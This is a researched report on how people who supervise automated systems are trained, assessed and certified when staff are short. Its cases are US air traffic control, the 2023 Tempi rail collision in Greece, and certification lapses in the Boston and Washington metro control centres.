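# Training and certifying people who supervise automated systems, when the organisation is short of staff, time or trainers

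## How overseers are trained, tested and signed off

Railway signalling, oil refining and ship navigation all rely on automatic equipment, and AI models now do part of the work in many offices. Organisations that use such systems usually assign an overseer, a person who watches the system, judges what it does and intervenes when it is wrong. Before overseers work alone, they normally go through qualification, a course of training, practice and assessment that ends when somebody with authority decides they are ready. People who already know the job have to do most of the teaching and assessing. Their time is the main resource qualification requires, so an organisation that is short of such people always has a reason to do less of it.

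Trainee air traffic controllers in the United States are a convenient example because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, publishes detailed training rules. Controllers are only partly overseers. Software tracks the aircraft and raises alerts, but controllers give the instructions themselves throughout their shifts, so they get far more practice than someone who watches a process that rarely fails.

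### Why watching is a skill of its own

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can raise the demands on the operator. She was writing mainly about process plants, where designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system takes practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators mostly need to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

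Overseers also need knowledge of the process, which is harder to recall when they seldom use it. People come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge thought they would remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who must suddenly step in lacks that feel. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she doubted that later generations would have their skills.

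Monitoring an automated system is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), drawing on vigilance experiments that go back to 1950, puts the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

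The paper argues from other people's studies and does not measure how fast skill fades in any particular job. The half-hour limit would not apply to a busy radar screen. Its practical conclusion, that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, still follows from fairly modest premises. Such systems seldom need human intervention, so operators learn little from the work itself. She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, regular simulator practice, both of which take people off the job. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted the practice to build general problem-solving strategies.

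Even well-trained overseers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. An air traffic controller makes an error of omission by overlooking two converging aircraft because no alert sounded, and an error of commission by following a mistaken prompt. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases.

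*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that experts as well as novices monitor automated systems less than they should, and that this is more likely when the systems are highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. In medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* also links both automation bias and complacency to high workload. Staff shortages tend to leave each person with more tasks and longer shifts, so they can weaken oversight even when everyone on duty is properly qualified.

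### From task list to live traffic

A newcomer needs two to six years to get from application to full certification as an air traffic controller, according to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The process begins before any trainee arrives, with a task analysis that works out what the job consists of so that the training can cover it. FAA's *Air Traffic Organization Technical Training Management* (2024) sets the rules for a cycle of identifying a training need, then delivering, evaluating and revising the course. For controllers, the result includes a checklist of tasks and subtasks, each with signs of good performance for an instructor to look for. Task analysis takes some hours of experienced people's time, and more whenever equipment or procedures change. If the list leaves out a task, as can easily happen with the handling of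 rare failures, trainees may never learn it or be tested on it.

Classroom teaching should establish that the trainee knows the rules, the vocabulary and the equipment. At the FAA's academy, recruits without experience take a 19-day introductory course and must score at least 70 per cent on the final test. They then take a specialised course of 37 to 66 days. This stage needs relatively few current staff because retired people can teach it. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) explains that virtually all the academy's trainers are former controllers. Some parts need a current controller to oversee them, however, and FAA officials told GAO that short-staffed facilities may be reluctant to release experienced people.

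Supervised practice is the part of training that strains staffing. It should show that trainees can apply what they have learned at the pace of real work, first in a simulator and then with live traffic. About 150 of the FAA's 313 facilities use former controllers, supplied by a contractor, for classroom and simulator lessons. According to the National Academies, these instructors cannot teach on live positions because they are not FAA employees and are no longer up to date with the facility's practice. Live training therefore falls to on-the-job trainers, who are qualified workers teaching during operations.

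The FAA's *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024) sets out who may train controllers. Trainers must normally have held full certification at their facility for at least 12 months. A supervisor recommends them, a panel reviews the choice, and they take a course in instruction. A supervisor watches them teach before certifying them, and re-evaluates them every year. During a live session, the trainer must plug in at the same position as the trainee, ready to take over. Each trainee normally has two or three regular trainers, who together give most of the instruction.

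In a model 40-hour week from NATCA (2023), the controllers' union, the trainee spends 16.5 hours on live positions and 4.5 hours in debriefing. During the live hours two people cover one position, and during the debriefing the trainer handles no traffic. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the FAA, reports that controllers averaged about four hours on position per eight-hour shift in 2025, or some 20 hours in a five-day week. One trainee's live hours therefore take up the equivalent of more than four-fifths of one controller's weekly time on position.

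### What makes an assessment worth having

Assessment should distinguish trainees who can do the job from those who have only completed the hours. The FAA's process includes monthly performance assessments, a certification skill check and written feedback from trainers after each shift. Each requires a qualified person to watch the trainee closely and write down what they saw.

An assessment is valid if it samples the real task, so that a pass is evidence that the trainee can do the job. A written paper on separation distances is a valid test of whether a trainee knows the distances, but a poor test of whether they can keep a dozen aircraft apart in bad weather. An assessment is reliable if two assessors who watch the same performance reach the same verdict. The written paper is reliable, because any two examiners will mark it alike, but that does not make it a valid test of controlling aircraft.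 An unreliable assessment cannot be valid, because a pass that depends on who the assessor was is weak evidence of the trainee's ability. Shared checklists and a fixed pass mark improve reliability, as does using more than one assessor, though that takes more staff time.

The FAA's aptitude test for controller applicants shows how hard it is to establish that a test is valid. The agency replaced an earlier test partly because questions and answers had leaked, so a good score no longer showed aptitude. To validate the new test, it gave a pilot version to 1,380 working controllers and compared their results with their supervisors' assessments. It also compared 620 students' scores with their final exam results at the academy. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation judged this process appropriate. But the National Academies report that by 2023 the FAA had not checked whether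 high scorers went on to succeed in the field, because too few of them had reached full certification.

Overseers are harder to assess, because the event that matters most may never happen while an assessor is watching. FAA rules require air traffic controllers who are requalifying after losing their certification to show that they can work under "normal workload conditions". This tests only ordinary work, so emergencies have to be practised and assessed in a simulator. Facilities that have one must include at least two hours of simulator training in their yearly refresher training.

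### Sign-off and what comes after

Sign-off is a named person's decision that a trainee may work alone. In air traffic control, trainees are signed off for one position at a time, so a trainee may handle ground traffic unsupervised while still learning to sequence arrivals. Every facility sets a minimum number of training hours for each position and a target number, which is actually the maximum. The certifying official must sign the report. Signing takes almost no time, and the signature's value comes from the hours of observation before it, but it looks much the same in the file whether or not those hours took place.

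Recertification, the periodic renewal of a certificate by retraining or retesting, is meant to check that people still have the skill. Controllers who have not worked a position recently enough lose their "currency" on it. Within 30 days of losing it, a supervisor may recertify them without further training if they perform satisfactorily under direct monitoring. Between 30 and 120 days, they need live training of up to half a beginner's target hours. From 120 days on, the limit rises to the full target, and they also need classroom and simulator work. These thresholds are in effect the agency's rough estimate of how quickly the skills Bainbridge described fade. A returning controller who needs training occupies a trainer much as a recruit does. All operational staff also do 16 hours of national safety training a year, in addition to their facility's own refresher programme.

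Performance monitoring continues between renewals. Supervisors who see a recurring weakness can assign training aimed at it, and under the rules they should rely on continuing assessment rather than on a single incident. A serious deficiency leads to decertification and remedial training. This process depends on poor performance being visible. A controller's mistakes often are, but an overseer whose system is nearly always right can stop paying attention for months with no visible result. One remedy is the seeded error, a known fault deliberately placed in the work to see whether the overseer catches it. Bainbridge was wary of a related idea, raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the system. Her objection applies less to occasional test items that the overseer learns about afterwards.

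### Competence, certificates and who issues them

Competence is the ability to do the task safely under real conditions, including rare and degraded ones. Certification is the formal record that somebody has met a stated standard. It is evidence of competence, but only as good as the training and testing behind it. A controller returning from a long absence may still be competent even though their certificate has lapsed. Another may hold a valid certificate after passing every check in quiet conditions, but be unable to cope with traffic in a storm.

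When an employer certifies its own staff, the assessors know the equipment and see the trainee every day, but they may feel pressure to pass the trainee because their organisation needs the shift filled. An outside licensing body doesn't face that pressure, which is one reason reactor operators in US nuclear plants need a licence from a federal regulator. However, outside assessors know less about the site and see the candidate only briefly.

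The FAA doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction, since it employs most of the controllers whose standards it sets. Its contract towers are closer to the outside model. Private companies staff these towers and must follow training plans that the FAA has approved, according to AVweb's *FAA Makes Contract Tower Hiring Path Permanent*. But the FAA also pays for the towers, and the programme is 18 per cent short of controllers, so the agency still has an interest in seeing the posts filled.

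### Three pressures on the process

Staff shortages, deadlines, budget cuts and output targets all give an employer reason to certify overseers faster or check them less. This pressure can affect the supply of qualified people, the assessment or the trainers.

A shortage of qualified staff makes it harder to train more. As of April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and 4,000 in training, including roughly 1,000 certified controllers who were retraining after a move. The FAA says training capacity is the primary constraint on growth. The National Academies attribute that constraint mainly to a lack of former controllers willing to teach in classrooms. Managers at busy facilities may also keep trainees working in positions they have already mastered instead of moving them on to the next, which helps cover the current shift but delays their full certification. The Inspector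 General plans to examine instructor availability in a new audit, according to AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training*.

Compressed assessment means fewer hours of observation, a shorter test or a narrower sample of conditions. Faster training does not prove that assessment has been compressed. The FAA reports that tower simulators cut training time by 27 per cent, which may be a real gain if trainees still face the same checks at the end. Training can also slow down when a system is under strain. At the FAA's en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, the average time to certify rose from 3.1 years in 2010 to 4.3 years in 2019. Over the same period, the share of recruits across all facilities who reached full certification fell from 81 to 61 per cent. An agency that kept its standard and accepted longer training and more failures would produce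 figures like these, but the National Academies committee did not claim to know the cause and urged the FAA to find it.

Unprepared trainers are the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the trainee gets the scheduled hours and the paperwork is complete. The FAA order, for example, relaxes a requirement for trainers at less complex facilities where trainees number more than 35 per cent of certified controllers. People there may teach certain positions, such as ground control, after six months' certification on them instead of the usual 12. The exception is narrow and may well be harmless, but it applies where trainees are most numerous and experienced trainers are scarcest, and these trainers also give their view on whether the trainee is ready to work alone.

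## The Tempi train collision and the newly certified station master

On the night of 28 February 2023, a passenger train bound for Thessaloniki collided head-on with a freight train near Tempi in Greece. Fifty-seven people died and 81 were seriously injured. The two trains had been approaching each other on the same track for about ten minutes. The station master who had sent the passenger train onto that track was working alone at Larissa, the last staffed station it passed. He had taken his final exams about a month earlier.

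Most of the detail comes from EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), the report of Greece's accident investigation body. Greece had no working body of this kind in 2023, so the investigation opened more than a year after the crash. The investigators repeatedly tried to interview the station master but never succeeded. They relied instead on recordings, panel logs and statements to the courts, so any account of what he was thinking that night is a reconstruction.

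### How the switches came to be in the wrong position

The line through Larissa has two tracks. Trains to Thessaloniki normally use one and trains to Athens the other. North of the station, a pair of switches numbered 118 connects them. In the "main" position, the switches keep a train on its own track, and in the "bypass" position they send it to the other.

Station masters work these switches from a control panel, a large sloping board with a diagram of the tracks and dozens of small lights. They can set a route automatically by pressing one button for its start and another for its end, and the equipment then moves every switch along the way. Or they can set it manually by turning a separate key for each switch. The centre position leaves the switch to the automatic system, a quarter-turn left selects "main" and a quarter-turn right selects "bypass". When setting a route manually, the station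 master must remember every switch on it, because any he forgets stays in the position set for the previous train.

The signalling renewal north of Larissa was years behind schedule and only partly finished, so the northbound exit signal was permanently red. Station masters had to authorise each northbound train to pass it, usually by radio. The line also had no working train protection system that could have stopped a train on the wrong track.

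At about 22:35, a local train was approaching from the north on the Athens-bound track. The station master turned switches 118 to bypass so that it could cross over to its place in the station, but he forgot two other switches on its route. The driver noticed, stopped and called him, and sorting this out took until 22:41. Three minutes later, the station master heard that IC-62, a passenger train from Athens that was running very late, had left the previous staffed station. He sent a colleague to move a faulty switch by hand. Then, probably around 22:46, he set IC-62's route to the north, again key by key. He turned several keys but left switches 118 on bypass.

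IC-62 left Larissa at 23:05. The station master had told its driver to pass the red signal and continue to Neoi Poroi, the next staffed station. He did not mention a change of track, which is fairly good evidence that he thought the train would stay on its own track. The driver answered "Thank you very much" instead of repeating the order, and the station master did not correct him. The freight train had just left Neoi Poroi on the Athens-bound track, which was the correct track for it. IC-62 crossed onto that track at about 23:08, and the trains collided shortly after 23:18.

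The wrong setting was therefore visible on the panel for some 20 minutes before IC-62 reached the switches. A small light next to key 118 showed it, but the key ring could partly hide that light. Two more lights in the lower left corner of the board showed the switch position. After the train crossed, lights along the wrong track came on for a little over a minute, but one pair of them had already been permanently red because of the unfinished works. The radio and telephones stood to the right of the panel, so during a call the station master had the lower left corner behind his left shoulder. Staff at another station had solved this by putting a desk in front of their panel.

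Somebody else may have noticed that the train was on the wrong track. *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη*, eleftheriaonline.gr's report from the later trial, covers the testimony of a level-crossing guard, who said that his colleague at the next crossing had been struck by the sight of it. This account is second-hand. The witness also said that guards had no power to intervene in train traffic.

### A course that everyone passed

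OSE, the state company that manages the tracks and employs the station masters, had lost most of its staff since the economic crisis. It had 564 permanent station masters at the end of 2010 and 133 at the end of 2022. Its organisation chart then called for 409, though EODASAAM doubts that the chart still fits today's smaller rail service. In 2021 OSE asked the government for 290 permanent employees and got initial approval for 119. Evaluation of the applications began only in January 2023.

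With people retiring in the meantime, OSE's board hired more than 200 people on fixed-term contracts in the summer of 2022, about 70 of them as station masters. They trained for six to seven months and began work in January 2023.

The station master on duty at Larissa was a 59-year-old former OSE employee who had returned on a permanent contract through a transfer scheme for public servants. He took the same course and exams as the fixed-term recruits and passed comfortably. His supervisor and colleagues remembered him as keen to learn and full of questions, if rather over-confident.

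Every trainee in the cohort scored between 7 and 10 in both the oral and the written exam, so the marks were little help in judging who was ready to work alone. A good class with good teachers could produce the same marks, but that explanation is hard to accept because OSE could show so little else for the course. The investigators obtained a list of classroom topics, the trainers' names, the dates, the exam content and the group's results. They did not get a syllabus for the practical part or any record of how OSE prepared its trainers, and they presumed that no such documents existed. That may be slightly unfair, since several organisations released papers slowly and only after their lawyers had read them, but what station masters said in interviews supported that presumption.

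After the classroom stage, OSE sent the trainees to stations to learn from people on shift. They moved between stations, which makes sense on a network where panels differ and some stations have none. But nobody kept track of what each trainee had practised, or with whom. The classroom teachers and the stations also exchanged no information about individual trainees, so a trainer could be supervising someone in live traffic without knowing that they were poorly prepared. The investigators thought the approach looked like a copy of the one OSE had used 20 years before.

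The on-the-job trainers were experienced station masters who also had trains to manage. OSE regarded their role as standard practice and had never defined it, and the investigators could not find out how it chose or prepared them. The trainers felt that nobody recognised them as trainers. Trainees qualified by passing an exam at the end of a course that was mainly theory. The trainers had seen the trainees handle real traffic but took no part in that exam or in any earlier assessment, so they had no formal say in whether a trainee was fit to work alone. The FAA, by contrast, has a supervisor watch controllers teach before certifying them as trainers, and it collects the trainers' written feedback on each trainee.

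New and experienced station masters told the investigators that it takes a year to a year and a half of practice to feel confident in the job. The Larissa station master had less than a month's experience. The estimate is far longer than the training, and two to three times the length of the six-month renewable contracts on which OSE hired most of the recruits. It is an opinion about confidence, not competence, and nobody measured either, but station masters with very different amounts of experience gave much the same answer.

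A long learning period is manageable if new people work beside experienced ones at first. OSE's managers instead assumed that a certified station master could cope with any situation, and this one was rostered to work nights alone.

### Learning the panel from colleagues

The panel at Larissa dated from the 1980s. Remote operation of the switches stopped in about 2017, and a contractor later restored it. ERGOSE, the OSE subsidiary that managed construction projects, handed the panel over to OSE on 1 November 2022. OSE left the training to the contractor, which supplied a generic manual for panels of that type and held one four-hour session at Larissa on 20 October.

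Larissa's station masters at the time were all veterans who had used the panel before 2017, and three of them reportedly attended. None of the new trainees had arrived yet. EODASAAM could not establish whether anyone later taught or tested the trainees on the particular panels they would use. It also found no written instructions for which switches to move for each train.

The contractor gave the only training session on record before the panel could set northbound departures automatically. OSE asked for this feature in November, pointing out that one local departure required checks on eight switches. On 23 December, once the panel had the feature, OSE instructed the Larissa staff to set routes with the start and target buttons. By the night of the collision, the panel had been able to set a route automatically for a train like IC-62 for about two months. A newcomer would have learned the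 panel mostly by watching colleagues, who went on using both the old method and the new one.

OSE also had no structured training for people who were already certified. It considered station masters competent for the rest of their careers once they had their initial certificate, regardless of later changes. The main reason it gave for not training them further was staffing, because a station master on a course cannot cover a shift. Staff typically learned about new equipment through sessions like the contractor's. Contracts specified how many people should attend, but OSE did not properly check who came.

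OSE had also once monitored its station masters' performance, but had stopped. Managers considered it impracticable with so few people, and staff expected any monitoring to end in punishment. In August 2022 OSE announced that it would use the signalling system's recordings to find and discipline anyone who set routes manually, but it never did so because it lacked the resources and had trouble retrieving the data. The investigators later used recordings of the Larissa panel to see how the station master had set his routes on earlier nights. A similar check in January or February 2023 might have shown that manual setting was still common there, though threatening staff with discipline was a poor way to find out why.

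### One person and 97 communications

OSE had decided that one station master was enough for the night shift at Larissa, which handled about 13 trains, compared with 20 in the morning and 28 in the afternoon. But the start of the night shift is busy, because many of its trains are due between ten o'clock and midnight, and late trains from the afternoon shift add to them. Many trains were late that evening. A broken overhead line had closed one track south of Larissa, and a local train had broken down to the north.

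The two afternoon station masters were worn out and had asked their colleague to come in early. He was handling calls by 21:45, and they left at about 22:10 and 22:20, although their shift officially ended at 23:00. If they had stayed until then, he would not have been alone when he set the route for IC-62, and one of them might have seen the key. However, it was accepted practice to leave once the next person had taken over. OSE's internal rules also made its traffic control division responsible for bringing in extra staff when traffic was disrupted, but it did not.

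The investigators counted 97 radio and telephone communications between 21:45 and 23:15. They averaged 23 seconds each, for a total of around 37 minutes, and 32 of them overlapped with others. Many had little to do with directing trains. The barriers at a level crossing had stuck down with the bells ringing, so residents kept phoning the station to complain, and then the police phoned about it too. The police also reported a man sitting on the tracks.

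Fifty of the 97 came in the last half hour, after about 22:45. By then the station master was setting IC-62's route or had just done so, so the busiest period better explains why he didn't notice his mistake than why he made it. The earlier mix-up with the local train probably played a larger part in causing the mistake. It had taken all his attention for at least six minutes, and it continued to bother him afterwards. The driver had filmed the incident to report it, and a member of the train's crew had been rude to the station master on an open radio channel. At 23:00 the control centre called to ask what had happened. At 23:15, with the two trains three minutes apart, he was on the phone to a colleague from the afternoon shift, asking what he should do about the report.

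The investigators found no clear sign that fatigue played a part in the collision, although some experienced station masters had worked very long runs of shifts, in one case 29 nights in a row. They considered the combination of pressures that night very rare, and a trap for someone without much experience. As Bainbridge argued about process plants, an operator needs the most skill when the equipment is failing, and this station master had no evident training for such conditions.

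### What training does not explain

The panel's recordings show that the station master had set IC-62's route automatically on each of the four previous nights, so he knew how to do it. Nobody can say why he used the keys instead on the fifth night, because he has not spoken to the investigators.

His choice was also ordinary. The same recordings show him switching between the two methods for other trains. Several station masters, including experienced ones, told the investigators that they routinely set certain routes manually, mostly for local trains or when equipment was out of order. Supervisors and managers knew this. Better classroom teaching on the rule would not have changed much if trainees then went to stations where senior colleagues ignored it.

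EODASAAM treats the forgotten key as a common human slip. People often leave out a step when some minutes pass between starting a sequence and finishing it, and EODASAAM attributes this more to the support they get from tools and colleagues than to what they know. Experienced staff make such slips too. The more experienced of IC-62's two drivers was on the regulator's list of certified trainers and examiners, yet he did not read back the order. There is also no sign that either driver questioned the switch setting when the switches sent the train onto the wrong track. Because of the broken overhead line, they had just driven from the previous station on that same track, which was not unusual on the Greek network.

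Training and experience are still part of the explanation. An experienced station master can read a train's movement on the panel within seconds, and several novices confirmed that they found this harder. Someone who has handled many bad evenings may also be quicker to cut a caller short and look back at the panel. The new station master abandoned automatic setting for this train on only one night, when there were breakdowns and delays. One might expect this of someone who had learned the job in normal conditions and never rehearsed abnormal ones, although a single night can't prove it. A longer course would not have moved the telephones or repaired the signal. A second person in the room might have helped more than either of those changes, but that also depended on having enough qualified staff.

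### Rule-breaking or a badly prepared railway

OSE finished its own investigation in August 2024. Its committee concluded that the station master and the drivers of IC-62 had failed to apply the General Traffic Regulation, or had applied it incorrectly. The national rail regulator, RAS, also listed many broken rules. These findings are accurate but incomplete. The station master did not follow an instruction to set routes automatically, and he and the driver skipped the required radio exchange.

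Staff broke these rules routinely and usually nothing happened, so OSE cannot tell from the breaches alone what to change. Its committee recommended strict application of the existing procedures. It also proposed more recruitment and stricter experience requirements for station masters at key stations, but gave no reasons for either. The experience requirements suggest that rule-breaking was not the whole explanation.

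OSE had dealt with earlier mistakes in the same way. On 11 and 22 November 2022, station masters made errors while operating switches remotely. OSE's internal reports attributed both errors to irregular action by the station master concerned, without examining the circumstances or suggesting how to prevent a repetition. This was partly because OSE's 1998 procedure required a section naming the people responsible and the regulations they had violated. But in a letter of 24 February 2023, four days before the collision, RAS asked whether OSE had analysed factors such as incomplete training and fatigue behind two derailments linked to remote switch operation.

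OSE's safety management system included a procedure for assessing the risks of significant changes, which listed new human resources as an example. As far as the investigators could tell, OSE did not apply it to the mass recruitment or the reactivated panel. RAS checked such matters only by sampling and had not looked at either case. An assessment beforehand would have had to consider what happens when dozens of new station masters, who each need a year or more to settle in, start work in the same month.

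The investigators' account also has limits. They name ten factors that may have influenced the station master when he set the route, from the layout of the panel to his worries about the earlier error, but they do not rank them. They cannot show that a better-trained person would have turned the key. European law also bars them from apportioning blame, which naturally directs their attention to the organisation. *Learning from the Tempi accident* (Accou, 2025), a presentation for the EU's rail agency, repeats their main conclusions, including that OSE could not guarantee its station masters' competence under all conditions. This is hardly independent support, because the agency provided two of the three original investigators. Even so, the investigators' account is the more useful one, because it explains why an apparently conscientious man broke a rule he knew and identifies things that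 OSE could fix.

### Training and trials since 2023

After the collision, RAS ordered OSE to stop using the station masters recruited in 2022 until it had taken agreed remedial action, and threatened it with fines. OSE ignored the order and had faced no consequences by the time the investigators reported in February 2025. OSE was so short of staff that withdrawing about 70 station masters might well have closed stations.

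OSE has introduced a form for assessing the performance of staff on six-month contracts. In early 2025 it still had no equivalent for permanent station masters, so the man on duty at Larissa would have remained exempt. OSE also told the investigators that it was preparing new procedures for safety communications and had installed 300 cameras in tunnels. The investigators' summary of OSE's measures mentions no new training course for station masters, although Hellenic Train, the company that ran both trains, reported intensive retraining for its drivers.

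EODASAAM recommended that OSE define the skills the job requires, train its trainers, reassess staff periodically and monitor their work through logged routes and recorded calls. All of this takes time from experienced staff, and OSE has fewer of them than before. It had 108 permanent station masters in September 2024, and was operating with about 45 per cent of the staff in its organisation chart, even counting some 400 contract employees. A law passed in December 2024 provides for more staff, and the state has raised OSE's annual funding from 45 to 75 million euros.

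The criminal trial opened in Larissa on 23 March 2026. According to protothema.gr's *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη*, the 36 defendants include current and former managers and employees of OSE, RAS, the transport ministry and Hellenic Train. The Greek state has joined the case in support of the charges, but only against three station masters and the former head of OSE's traffic inspection department in Larissa. Victims' relatives objected that this takes attention away from the defendants on trial over the missing safety systems. The night-shift station master's lawyer also opposed the state's participation, citing his client's inexperience and the long absence of those systems, enikos.gr's *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη* reports.

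The investigators worry that prosecutions may harm safety, because courts use railway companies' internal accident reports as evidence, which gives staff a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. OSE was already poor at learning from mistakes.

The court has since begun to hear witnesses, including the station master on duty at Neoi Poroi that night. Protothema.gr's *Σταθμάρχης Νέων Πόρων στη δίκη για τα Τέμπη* quotes her as saying that her colleague had obviously forgotten key 118, had not set the route automatically and had not watched the train leave. The prosecutor then asked whether she would have managed in his place, and she said no.

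## Metro control centres in Boston and Washington

Inspectors in Boston and Washington examined how two metro control centres certified their staff while the centres were operating, and had access to the files and the people concerned. Their evidence on certification is therefore more direct than that from the Tempi collision, where investigators had to reconstruct a station master's training from incomplete records more than a year later. The inspectors provide less evidence about consequences, because they were not trying to explain a particular accident.

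### What the controllers supervise

A control centre is the main place from which staff direct a metro, according to APTA's *Operations Control Centers* (2025), a US industry standard. Its desk staff are called dispatchers in Boston and rail traffic controllers in Washington. Greater Greater Washington, a local news site, explains that Washington split its six lines among three desks, each with two controllers, because one pair could not have kept track of all six lines.

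Washington's controllers direct train movements and authorise crews to work on the tracks. In 2020 their duties also included cutting and restoring power to the third rail, which supplies the trains with electricity, and starting the tunnel fans during a fire. Their software displays the trains and raises alarms, but each controller chooses how to arrange the alarm screen. The regional safety regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), found no procedure or training on which alarms must stay visible. WMSC's *Audit of Metrorail's Control Center and Rail Operations* (2025) warns that controllers could overlook an alarm as a result.

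Until 2009, trains on Metrorail, Washington's metro, normally ran under Automatic Train Operation, which did most of the driving. Metrorail suspended it after a fatal collision near Fort Totten station. Federal investigators concluded that Metrorail had failed to maintain and monitor its train control equipment properly. Operators were still driving by hand in 2020. WMSC's *Audit of the Department of Rail Transportation* (2020) points out that controllers need significantly more steps to manage the same movements when trains are driven manually. The control centre's procedures still assumed that trains usually ran automatically, so they understated the controllers' work.

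### Boston's lapsed certificates

In April 2022 the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), the US agency responsible for urban transit, began inspecting the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway and light rail. Some problems in the control centre seemed too urgent to leave for the final report, so on 15 June, while the inspection was still under way, FTA issued *Required Actions to Address Findings from Federal Transit Administration Safety Management Inspection* (2022), better known as Special Directive 22-6. It covers certificates, staffing and working hours, but does not describe how far Boston's lines are automated.

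MBTA records up to 29 April showed that 13 of the 16 heavy rail dispatchers, who manage the subway lines, and six of the 11 supervisors had not completed their right-of-way safety recertification. This covers safety on and beside the tracks and is due every two years. On the Green Line, which is light rail, four of the 14 dispatchers had not completed their annual dispatching recertification.

For any one dispatcher, the Green Line lapse is more serious than the lapse in track-safety training. Dispatchers work indoors and can route trains well without having renewed their track-safety training, but they still need it because their instructions affect crews on the tracks. After Metrorail lowered the level of track-safety training it required of its controllers, WMSC argued in 2020 that people who authorise track work should understand what they are authorising. The four Green Line dispatchers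 were in regular practice and most were probably still competent, but they had no current certificate for their main task.

The right-of-way lapses are stronger evidence of an organisational failure at MBTA. Individual oversights might explain four people out of 14 missing a renewal, but when 13 out of 16 miss one, the employer has more or less stopped running the renewals. FTA does not say how overdue any of the certificates were, and a delay of two weeks would be much less worrying than one of a year.

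The control centre was also short of people. Four of its 18 budgeted heavy rail dispatcher posts and two of its 11 supervisor posts were vacant, and its managers had asked for 20 dispatchers. The vacancies would leave 14 dispatchers and nine supervisors, but the certification counts include 16 and 11. People covering from other posts might account for the difference, but FTA doesn't explain it.

The MBTA control centre had no dedicated trainer, and the supervisors and managers who did the training also covered dispatchers' shifts. MBTA's rules allowed staff to work 20 hours and return after four hours off. Heavy rail dispatchers regularly worked 16-hour shifts and occasionally 20-hour ones. As at OSE, when someone attended a course, somebody else had to cover their shift. FTA accepted that the staff shortage was systemic but did not accept it as an excuse. It concluded that MBTA had created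 a process in which staff had to work without certificates, while tired, and often in several roles at once.

### Rosters with three signatures

FTA gave MBTA 48 hours to start proving that the people on its rosters held current certificates. Before each week's service, MBTA had to submit a schedule for each line. The schedule listed the length of each person's shift, the hours since their previous shift and the date of their latest training and certification. The director of operations, the chief of safety and the general manager had to sign it. Within 24 hours of each day's service, MBTA also had to send the schedule that people had actually worked. The submissions were to continue for at least six weeks, and until FTA was satisfied.

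The signatures make it hard for senior managers to claim later that they did not know. The daily record is at least as important, because shortages tend to cause last-minute substitutions that no weekly plan contains. Including certificates and rest periods in the same document also helps, since MBTA could otherwise have replaced an uncertified dispatcher by giving a certified colleague a double shift. FTA also forbade MBTA to schedule supervisors for supervisory and dispatching duties at the same time, which would have been another easy way to cover a shortage.

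However, a roster can only show that a certificate is in date, and it does not create more dispatchers. To fill the roster, MBTA could renew certificates properly, renew them hastily or run fewer trains. FTA seems to have seen the risk of hasty renewals, since a separate action in the directive required MBTA to address the quality of dispatchers' training and the certification of new candidates.

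A permanent fix took much longer than 48 hours. On 5 July 2022, FTA approved MBTA's plan for keeping certificates current. MBTA then issued an order on certification requirements, wrote procedures for checking certificates before each shift and put the renewal intervals in its rulebook. It also built a digital system for tracking renewals and developed separate recertification programmes for heavy and light rail dispatchers. On 8 August 2024, MBTA asked to close the plan, and FTA (2025) agreed in a letter of 27 March 2025, 33 months after the directive. By then, FTA staff had watched recertification classes over ten months, which is better evidence than the dates alone. The letter covers only one of the directive's seven required actions.

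Regulators can also limit the work to what the staff can handle. In Washington, WMSC worried about overtime and fatigue among the controllers who switch track power on and off, a job Metrorail had by then moved to separate power desks. Greater Greater Washington's *New management and procedures but safety lapses persist* reports that the commission limited Metrorail to 30 work locations on the tracks at any time overnight, or ten for each of the three power desks. A cap like this reduces the risk whether or not certification is effective. It probably also slows maintenance, which gives managers a reason to recruit.

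### Managers who certified the people they needed

WMSC began its first audit of Washington's control centre in January 2020. It interviewed 21 of the 26 controllers then employed, away from the workplace so they could speak freely. It issued 21 findings that September. Metrorail had 30 certified controllers in July 2020, about as many as five years earlier, and said it would need more than 50 once it opened a planned fourth desk. Some controllers had worked 26, 28 or 29 days in a row. Of the 41 students in the six most recent training classes, ten were never certified and nine others had since left or moved to different jobs.

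The Boston centre had not carried out the renewals. The Washington centre did certify people, but the certificates were little evidence of competence. Assistant superintendents, who supervised the controllers, sometimes certified or recertified people whose failure would have left a gap in their own roster. Instructors and managers also certified their own colleagues. A separate Metrorail quality group certified train operators, but it was only sometimes involved in the control centre.

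The auditors describe this conflict of interest but do not identify any controller who passed undeservedly. The tests were probably too weak to reveal such a case. They used the same few scenarios every year, so controllers knew in advance what to prepare. In the fire and smoke scenario, a controller could in theory take 29 minutes to start the ventilation fans and still pass. Controllers and managers had a low opinion of the process, and one of them called it "a farce".

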